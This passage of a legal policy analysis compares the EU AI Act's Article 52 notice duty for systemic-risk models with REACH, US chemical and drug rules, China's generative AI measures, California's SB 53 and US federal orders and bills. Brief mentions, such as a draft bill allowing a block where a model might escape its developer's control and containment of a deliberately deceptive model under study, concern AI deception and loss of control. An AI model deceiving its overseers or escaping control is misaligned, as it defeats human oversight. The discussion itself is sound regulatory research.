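Legislators could instead follow product law and, for example, forbid anyone to place a systemic-risk model on the Union market without notifying the Commission at least sixty days before. The breach would then be the release without notice, so the definitions and the exclusion for development could stay as they are. A developer that abandoned a training run would not be in breach, and a foreign developer could comply whenever it chose to enter the market.

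Such a rule would be easier to enforce and would still let the AI Office anticipate releases. But the office would usually hear of a model later than under the Commission's current reading, often after training had finished, and every developer would have to plan its launch around the sixty days. The office would also learn nothing about models that companies don't release. To cover those, legislators would have to base the duty on training or internal use and choose some other connection with the Union, such as the location of the computers or staff.

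## Laws that combine a research exemption with advance notice

Some laws in other fields exempt research from their main duty but still require someone to notify an authority in advance. The closest comparison with the AI Act is REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which Pistillo uses to interpret the Act's distinction between scientific and product-oriented research. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

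### Chemicals research under REACH

ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) explains that REACH treats small experiments and industrial trials differently. REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or chemical research carried out under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. A company that does only this does not have to register the substance, because registration starts at one tonne a year. The limit applies to the whole legal entity, so the company cannot stay below it by dividing the work among its laboratories.

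Product-oriented research is development work that uses a pilot plant or production trials to improve a process or test uses for a substance. It can involve any quantity. Article 9 exempts it from registration for five years if the company notifies ECHA. The notice identifies the company and the substance, gives any hazard classification, estimates the quantity for the year and lists the customers taking part. If a company makes 11 tonnes a year and needs 2 for trials, it notifies ECHA of the 2 and registers on the basis of the other 9.

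ECHA then has two weeks to check that the notice is complete. The company may start once ECHA confirms this, or after two weeks if ECHA has not told it otherwise. ECHA can impose conditions at any time during the exemption, such as requiring that none of the substance reaches the public and that the company collects whatever is left over. An extension beyond five years requires a decision from ECHA, and the company must justify the extension with a research programme.

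Article 9 of REACH exempts this research only from the articles it lists, all of which are connected with registration. The rest of REACH still applies, so a restriction on a dangerous substance covers pilot trials unless the restriction itself exempts them. The exclusion in Article 2(8) of the AI Act is much broader because it covers the whole Act.

Under REACH, supplying a substance to listed customers for a trial does not end the exemption, as long as the general public cannot obtain the substance. ECHA nevertheless regards any such trial as placing the substance on the market. Under the AI Act, placing a model on the market ends the exclusion.

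A company that makes more than a tonne of a substance in the EU solely for trials abroad must still notify ECHA or register, so this duty does not depend on a sale in Europe either. Its customers cannot notify in its place, because they never had to register. The company can later update its quantities or report that the research has ended, but Article 52 has no such procedure.

REACH's research rules look stable for now. The Council of the EU (2026) published a text of a new regulation on ECHA that deletes many of REACH's provisions on how the agency is organised but leaves Article 9 unchanged. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported in August that no major changes to REACH were likely in the near future.

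### New chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempts research from the notice requirement itself. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2016), anyone who intends to manufacture a new chemical substance, or an existing one for what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has classed as a significant new use, must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The provision begins by listing exceptions to this rule, one of which refers to the subsection on research. A copy of the U.S. Code on the legal research site Counsel Stack, current into 2026, begins the same way.

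The exemption covers substances made "only in small quantities solely for" research, according to the EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*. The EPA's rules define a small quantity as no more than the research reasonably needs, with no fixed weight limit. Research to develop a product also qualifies, and companies don't need to apply for the exemption, according to the EPA's *Research and Development (R&D) Exemption*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2012), a company must still warn its own researchers, and anyone it directly supplies with the substance for research, about any health risk. The company therefore manages the risk itself until it wants to go beyond research, when the EPA receives its first notice.

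Before 2016, a manufacturer could usually start production when the review period ended, unless the EPA had acted. Congress then required the EPA to make a finding about the risk of each new substance. If the EPA misses its deadline, the manufacturer may get its fee back, but it must still wait for the finding before starting production. The requirement, originally a notice followed by a waiting period, is now close to an approval requirement.

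### Drug trials in the United States

American law forbids companies to put a new drug on the market without approval, but it exempts drugs under investigation. To use this exemption for a trial on people, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application describes how the sponsor makes the drug, what animal tests have found and how the trial will work.

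The sponsor may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, even if the FDA has not responded, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", for example because the trial would put participants at unreasonable risk. The FDA can also let the trial begin sooner.

Laboratory and animal experiments need no such application. Some trials of drugs already on sale are also exempt, provided they do not significantly increase the risk and are not meant to support a new use of the drug. Notice is therefore required when research first endangers a person. The sponsor is whoever starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, and may be a university doctor with no product to sell. Sponsors have to file even though most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

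### Real-world tests under Article 60

The AI Act's research exemption, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, sets the conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in this way, including those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring.

The developer sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) in the country where it wants to run the test. It needs the authority's approval for both the plan and the test. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the developer may treat both as approved. Where national law does not recognise tacit approval, the developer must wait for explicit approval.

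Participants must generally give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test may last six months and may be extended for another six.

Article 60 does not cover general-purpose models as such, so it gives developers no way to get a training run approved and authorities no power to stop one.

### Generative AI services in China

China requires notice at public launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

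Article 17 requires the provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator reads this category broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots.

Article 17 sets no waiting period. The earlier algorithm rules it refers to let a company file within ten working days after a service starts, but in practice the regulator expects generative AI providers to finish the process before launch. Under the algorithm rules, officials have 30 working days to deal with a complete filing, and their silence does not count as consent.

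The Chinese exclusion covers internal use as well as research, so a company need not prove that its work is scientific. It could train a very large model and use it privately for years without filing anything under these measures. This fits the measures' main concern, which is what the public will read, but it could keep a regulator from learning early about the most capable models.

### What Article 52 lacks

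| Rule | What requires notice | Minimum wait | Research outside the duty | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, Article 9 | Product-oriented research with a tonne or more a year | Two weeks, or less if ECHA confirms sooner | Scientific research below a tonne a year | The work may begin |
| US chemicals law | Making a new substance beyond research | 90 days' notice, and until the EPA makes a finding | Small quantities made solely for research | The manufacturer must keep waiting |
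| US drug law | A human trial of an investigational drug | 30 days, or less if the FDA agrees | Laboratory and animal studies; some trials of marketed drugs | The trial may begin |
| AI Act, Article 60 | A real-world test of certain high-risk systems | Until approval, or 30 days | Laboratory testing | The test may begin, if national law recognises tacit approval |
| China's 2023 measures | A public service that could influence opinion | Until filing is complete, in practice | Technology not offered to the public | The provider has no approval |
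| AI Act, Article 52 | Knowledge that a model meets or will meet the condition | None | Disputed | The developer may carry on |

Most of these laws link the research exemption to the notice requirement. Article 9(1) of REACH grants the exemption, and Article 9(2) requires the notice "for the purpose of" paragraph 1. The American prohibition on new chemicals opens by referring to its research exemption. China's measures contain no such cross-reference, but one is hardly necessary because both the exclusion and the filing duty depend on whether a company serves the public. The AI Act's research exemption (Article 2(8)) and notice requirement (Article 52) do not refer to each other, and they use different criteria.

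The chemicals and drug laws also identify the notifier by its current activity, manufacturing a substance or starting a trial, whether or not it will later sell anything. Under Article 52, the notifier is instead a provider, and on a literal reading a developer becomes a provider only by releasing a model.

Article 60 of the same Act avoids this difficulty by allowing "providers or prospective providers" to run tests at any time before release. Legislators had a term for a developer that has released nothing yet, and they left it out of Article 52. A developer could fairly argue that the omission was deliberate. The Commission could reply that the two articles come from different parts of a long negotiation, so the difference may be an accident, and that recital 112 plainly provides for notices about unfinished models. The comparison still weakens the intention reading somewhat, because under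 that reading a prospective provider counts as a provider.

REACH gives the Commission some support. Parliament and the Council evidently saw no contradiction in exempting product development from a law's central duty while still requiring notice of it. But they set out that arrangement in full in REACH, and a court would need more than their general approval of the idea to read it into Article 52.

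A failure to reply by the Commission is a smaller problem. Article 52 does not make a developer wait, so it does not need to specify what happens without a reply. A legislator that added a waiting period would have to decide whether the developer may proceed if the authority has not replied by the end of it. Letting the developer proceed means that an understaffed authority loses its chance to object, whileblocking the developer means that the same authority can delay a launch indefinitely by falling behind.

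The deadline also depends on which event the notice must precede. For the company in the earlier worked example, which began pre-training on day 0, notice was due by day −16 under the Commission's reading. A rule modelled on REACH, with two weeks' notice before training, would move the deadline to day −14, and one modelled on the rules for drug trials would move it to day −30. If the company planned to release the model on day 200, a rule requiring 90 days' notice before release would put the deadline at day 110, about six weeks after pre-training ended.

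The REACH-style rule would give the AI Office almost as much warning as it gets now, and the rule's deadline would be easier to apply. It would be counted back from the start of training, a date in the company's own records. The Article 52 deadline runs from the day the company learned something, which officials would have to reconstruct afterwards.

### Where the comparison with chemicals and drugs fails

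The chemicals and drug laws impose requirements during research because research itself can injure people. Workers in a pilot plant may inhale a substance that has never been sold, and trial volunteers take a drug years before pharmacies stock it.

Pre-training has no close equivalent, because hardly anyone uses the unfinished model. A thief could steal it, but it is usually worth less than a finished one. If danger to people during research were the only reason for early notice, requiring notice two weeks before training begins would be hard to justify. The requirement has to be justified instead by the purpose in recital 112, which is to help the AI Office prepare.

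Internal use is more like a drug trial or a pilot plant, because employees rely on the model's answers and an agent may change the company's code or act on computers outside the company. Pistillo notes that an agent that automates AI research may also need information about the company's security and oversight. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, partly because people may no longer understand a technology that increasingly designs its own successors. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

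The comparison with chemicals and drugs therefore supports notice before substantial internal use more strongly than notice before training. Article 52 emphasizes training instead, and requires no further notice when thousands of employees start using the finished model.

REACH's idea of controlled conditions can apply at this stage with some adjustment. Pistillo suggests that REACH regulates scientific research lightly partly because such conditions would contain an accident. ECHA's examples include restricting a substance to qualified people and collecting the waste. A laboratory studying a deliberately deceptive model could cut it off from the internet, limit who may access the weights and delete them afterwards. A coding agent with access to most of a company's software is not in controlled conditions in any useful sense, even if every user is an employee.

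Quantity is a much worse fit. REACH can use a tonne as its limit because people are generally more likely to be exposed to a substance when there is more of it. Training compute stays the same however many copies of the model a company runs. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might sit unused on one server, while a company runs thousands of copies of a model trained with a tenth as much. Compute is more like a rough guess at a substance's toxicity than a measure of its weight. For internal use, the number of running copies, the number of users and the model's permissions would be a better equivalent of the tonne.

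Regulators also have less to examine when a developer notifies them before training, because there is no model to test yet. Before a drug trial, the FDA can read the animal data and the dosing plan. ECHA knows at least which substance a company is making, and often its hazards. A thirty-day review of a compute estimate would mostly delay the developer. A review of the same length would be far more useful before internal use or release, when officials could read test results and ask the developer for more.

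Consent is another obstacle. A drug trial participant can hear about the risks and refuse, and Article 60 generally gives the people in a real-world test the same choice. But the harms that Chapter V mainly addresses, such as a large cyberattack carried out with a model's help, would fall on people who had no part in the research and whose agreement the developer cannot seek beforehand. For general-purpose models, a legislator could not rely on consent to protect people as it does in drug trials, and would have to depend more on the developer's precautions and on an authority able to check them.

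## American rules tied to training, internal use or release

American lawmakers wrote their rules for general-purpose models without the AI Act's definition of a provider. They have attached duties to planned training, internal use and release. Comparing these rules helps to distinguish the problems caused by the EU's choice of trigger from those that any early notice would face.

Most of the American texts use the term "frontier model" and set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The company in the earlier worked example, with its training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have no obligations under them.

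### Reports on planned training

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so. These were, roughly, large general-purpose models that could help someone make a biological weapon, mount a serious cyberattack or cause comparable harm. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

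The order covered "potential" dual-use models, which could include a model that existed only as a plan and could not yet help anyone make a weapon. It also placed the duty on a "company", a term that applies whether or not the business has sold anything. The conflict in Article 52 therefore could not arise under the order.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they were carrying out or planned to begin within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would also have had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

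Fixed reporting dates are easy to enforce, but they can allow a company to finish a training run before it has to report it. Reports for the third quarter were due by 15 October, so a company that decided on 1 July to train for sixty days from 1 August could have finished before its report was due. This would have been rare, since companies usually book the chips for such a run long in advance.

The order's legal basis was open to dispute. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 also lets the government demand information from companies, and Commerce has long used it to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Supporters of the order saw the AI reports as another such survey. Critics, including Republican politicians and business groups, replied that Congress had passed the Act to secure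 supplies, and that a standing duty to report every large training run amounted to regulating a new technology.

Section 705's broad wording favored the supporters, but its purpose favored the critics, because an industrial survey normally measures what an industry can produce, whereas Commerce wanted to know how dangerous particular models were. No court settled the question. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Commerce never issued a final rule.

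### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute.

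A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the training run, long before the total compute passes 10^26 operations. Planning a run is not enough, so the definition is narrower than the one in the 2023 order. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, which does not describe a half-trained model. But the reference to the compute a developer intends to use would have no purpose if only finished models counted.

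A developer's early status gives the state little advance information about new models. A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers all the company's frontier models at once, so readers could not tell from it that a new one was coming. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but a training run without such an incident requires no report.

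A developer must provide information about a particular model when it deploys that model. Deploying a model means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Making it available mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

This definition settles several questions that the AI Act leaves open. A laboratory that lends a model to specialists to look for dangerous behaviour has not deployed it, but one that gives ten customers a preview for their ordinary work has. Internal use, however heavy, is not deployment, because a company's own staff are not third parties. A tester who is also a future customer remains a hard case, but because the definition uses the word "primary", a court would at least know to ask what the access was mainly for.

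A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that companies already publish can serve as the report.

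The statute sets no lead time, so a company could post the report a minute before opening access, and officials would see it when the public does. A report posted that late is almost useless to a regulator that wants to prepare for the release, though it helps anyone later check what the company knew at launch.

A separate provision on internal use is more useful before a model's release. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

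If a company uses a new model internally for half a year before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the office should receive one or two summaries in that time. These may not help the office much, because the statute does not require the company to name the model or give its training compute or planned release date. The duty also covers only assessments the company has made. The company could not stop making them altogether, because its published framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and it must comply with that framework. But it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess.

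*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. By that standard the gaps matter less, since the legislature did not aim to give officials a schedule of upcoming releases. Lawmakers did show some interest in earlier certainty about which developers the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering how far developers can determine before training whether the law will cover them.

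### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act that defined deploying a model to include using it, except as reasonably necessary for training or evaluation. The Act's pre-deployment duties would therefore have applied to heavy internal use for other purposes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing on amendments that dropped this approach and moved the bill close to California's law, in which deployment means supply to others.

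The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Officials can use the register to see which companies build frontier models, but it does not give them notice of individual models.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Trust but Verify* describes both states' laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws together for their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might come across an unreleased model, but the yearly audits aren't timed to a model's development or release. None of the three states requires a notice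 like the one in Article 52.

### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 applies to "covered frontier models" and uses no compute threshold. Officials measure models' cyber capabilities in a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Strong biology capabilities would not qualify a model that was poor at hacking.

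Measuring capability avoids the weaknesses of compute as a proxy, but it requires a model to test. Developers also cannot calculate in advance whether a model will qualify, because the benchmark is secret. The order therefore calls for a framework in which developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give officials access for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they would choose together with the government.

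The period is at most 30 days, counted back from the model's release to trusted partners. Press reports of a 30-day review before *public* release were therefore wrong, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have the model before the public does, so the public might get access months later or never. Earlier plans reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the same article.

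Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order sets no penalty for declining to take part, and section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump could hardly have gone further without Congress, because a president needs a statute to forbid a company to sell something, and the order doesn't rely on a specific one. *Chokepoint State* concludes that a compulsory version without statutory backing would soon have failed in court.

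Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported within days that OpenAI would take part. The government then used export controls as well. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and treated access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, as an export. Anthropic disabled both models.

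Commerce did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis, because it lets Commerce impose licence requirements privately where an activity may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters for years against particular buyers of chips, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to. According to DW, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

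Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request. OpenAI released the model generally in July, after officials had agreed. The paper calls this de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, does too, and adds that nobody knows what a company must do to get the licence.

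"Licensing" fairly describes the effect on OpenAI, which changed its launch plans because officials asked it to, but it describes the law less accurately. A company could still release a model without asking, and Commerce would have to find a legal power that applied. Export controls suit models served from a company's own computers, where it can cut off foreign users, but would be of little use once the weights were on the internet.

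The framework was still secret in the autumn. An official said in early August that the administration had finished it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the public still could not read it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported the same on 13 October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had a copy, and whether it restricted sharing models with other governments, a point that matters to the UK's testing programme. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent, but the CBS reports support his account of the secrecy.

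### Proposals in Congress

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, in committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a scheme much like California's, with a transparency report due before or at deployment. Larger developers would also register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

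The largest companies would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that could see their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. So it might know about an unreleased model months before any official did.

The bill does not require notice of planned training or an upcoming launch, but it would let the Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

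The definitions in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may make its power over development hard to apply. Like California's law, the bill covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it omits California's reference to compute the developer "intends to use". It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and is "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The second condition presumably ties the bill to Congress's constitutional power over commerce.

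A company halfway through its first large run could therefore argue that it had no frontier model yet, so the Secretary had nothing to suspend. A developer can raise almost the same objection against Article 52. The government could reasonably reply that the words "initiated the training of" would be pointless if only finished models counted, and that Congress could hardly have given the Secretary a power over development that never applied to a model in development. The bill is still in committee, and its sponsors could remove the doubt by copying one phrase from California's law.

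In October 2026 the press obtained a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess laboratories and their models. They would report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

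Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft mostly unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court for an order instead of issuing one itself. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. Evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates objected strongly and that Anthropic promised revisions.

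Requiring a court's consent protects companies against sudden, unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. It also makes early information more valuable. If Commerce first heard of a dangerous model at launch, it would have to gather evidence, draft a petition and persuade a judge while people were using the model. Neither the draft's periodic evaluations nor its 72-hour reports guarantee that Commerce will know of a model before launch.

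Another approach is to require testing without a power to block release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that CAISI's staffing would limit how effective the rule could be. The proposal is in effect a notice requirement with a waiting period. It would give CAISI only this time to act, so CAISI would need to use it well.

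Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reported in October (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Such a duty would apply to a company's internal use of AI even if no model were released, so it would cover the internal research systems that Pistillo struggles to bring within the AI Act.

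A duty to report automated AI research would need a careful threshold. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a duty to report "using AI in development" would apply to all of them every day. Regular reports on how much of its research a company has automated would be more informative than a notice on the day automation began.

### One model under five rules

Suppose a company decides on day −120 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for release in America and Europe. The run starts on day 0. Because the company has ten times as many chips as the one in the earlier example, the run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 18 and ends on day 36. Staff start using the model on day 60, trusted partners start using it to secure their own networks on day 150, and the public gets it on day 180.

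| Rule | First information about this model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Quarterly report on planned training | Between about day −105 and day −13, depending on the quarter |
| Article 52, on the Commission's reading | Notice of the compute estimate | By day −106 |
| SB 53 | Public transparency report; perhaps an earlier summary on internal use | By day 150 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access for officials, if the company volunteers and the NSA designates the model | Day 120 at the earliest, unless the company asks about designation sooner |
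| FRONTIER Act | Public transparency report; perhaps an earlier report of a catastrophic risk | By day 150 |

The transparency reports are due on day 150, not day 180, because trusted partners who use the model for their own work are third parties. If the partners had the model mainly to evaluate it, the reports would not be due until the public launch.

Officials learn of the model at least 133 days sooner under the training rules than under the others, unless one of the possible earlier contacts in the table takes place. But the earlier notice gives them an estimate and a plan instead of a model to test.

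### Objections

The objection about legal authority is the easiest to meet, because legislators can resolve it by passing a law. The 2023 order was vulnerable because it based a duty to report training on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial production. If Congress plainly required such reports, the duty would no longer depend on that act. States don't need a specific grant of power. Until Congress acts, however, a president can rely only on old statutes or companies' goodwill, and the events of June 2026 suggest that the two are hard to separate.

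The First Amendment raises harder questions. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a rule restricting open release of models, or access to them through an API, would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such restraints to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher also think that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would leave the government more room to control the weights. A duty only to give notice does not restrain release, so the prior restraint argument is much stronger against a standstill or a power to block.

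A company might object instead that the law forces it to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, such as a compute estimate, but less tolerant of laws that make them give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because that forced them to express views on a contested subject. The reports went to the state's attorney general only on request, so keeping a document out of public view does not remove the objection.

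By that reasoning, SB 53's risk summaries are more exposed to legal challenge than a notice like Article 52's would be. The state could answer that SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product, not what its customers may read, and lets each company choose its own method of assessment. That answer seems good for cyberattacks and weapons, where the risk does not depend on anyone's taste in content. But the legal risk remains, and it grows with every judgment the law requires the company to make.

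SB 53 lets a company redact its published reports to protect trade secrets or security, provided it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. Redaction works for a report at launch, but it would not work for a notice of planned training, because the size and date of the run are both the trade secrets and the information the notice is meant to convey. The government would have to receive the notice in full and keep it confidential.

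In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets and then reveals them. A clear promise of confidentiality in the statute would therefore give developers a basis for seeking compensation after a leak, though it would not make the information secret again.

The dispute over whether federal law should override state law is about who receives the information. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft, would have overridden state law for only three years unless Congress renewed the override, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).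 Anthropic's draft would also override the three state laws, though the company conceded that the draft's wording was too loose.

A single federal office could prepare for a release better than three state offices, since it could call on CAISI and the NSA. Developers would also have only one set of filings to guard. But the FRONTIER Act does not require advance notice, and it would very probably prevent states from adding that requirement. If Congress wants to override state law on advance notice, it has good reason to decide first whether developers should have to notify anyone before launching a model.

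### What a training trigger changes

The main legal objections to Article 52 do not apply to a duty that starts with training. Such a duty does not depend on whether a company that has sold nothing is a provider. It also does not conflict with an exclusion for work before release, because neither the 2023 order nor SB 53 has one. The duty covers models that never leave the company, and a developer that abandons a training run has only reported a plan it did not complete.

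The law must then identify developers by what they intend to do. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would have owed a report once it planned a training run within six months, and the Commerce Department would have had to decide whether the company had an actual plan or only an ambition. California's law avoids most of that difficulty because it applies once training begins, which a company's computing logs can prove. The developer's intention matters only for predicting the total computing power. The start of training is the right time for advance notice, but California does not require a notice then. In the example above, a notice on day 0 would have given officials 150 days' warning, and the date would have been hard to dispute.

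An intention to train a model is easier to prove than an intention to release one, because preparing for training leaves records. A company that plans to use 10^26 FLOP has to reserve chips, pay for electricity and decide how large the model will be, whereas it can decide to enter a market within hours.

A rule triggered by training also lacks the link to a territory that supplying a market there provides. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered American companies and anyone in the United States. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to operate in interstate or foreign commerce. SB 53's definitions don't refer to any place, but this has caused little difficulty so far because so many leading laboratories are in California. The United States can regulate training by nationality or location and still receive notice from most of the developers it cares about, but the European Union cannot, because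 most of those developers train their models elsewhere and come under its jurisdiction only when they plan to supply Europeans.

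## How regulators can anticipate a release

If a developer accepts the Commission's reading of Article 52 and files its notice on time, the AI Office has a compute estimate, usually several months before launch. The office may learn more in that time if the developer cooperates voluntarily or if the office uses its legal powers, but those powers are better suited to models already on the market than to unreleased ones.

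### Dialogue and the Code's deadlines

In its Guidelines, the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" with the AI Office while a model is in training, partly so that the model can reach the market on time. According to the Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. A developer does not have to mention a release date in these talks, but it has good reason to if it wants to avoid surprises in launch week.

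*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets firmer dates. It calls for a model report and a safety framework from signatories, with the framework describing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days. The two-week limit comes first only if the company files its notice less than six weeks before release.

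The model report contains test results, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and an account of how it has used the model, including to develop other models. The report is due by the time of release, but a company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report has to cover only the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risk landscape, so officials can receive the full test results as late as three weeks after release.

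In the worked example, the company had to give notice by day −16. If it files that day and releases the model on day 200, the dates are as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −16 | The AI Office receives the compute estimate |
| 12 | Last day for the company to confirm its framework |
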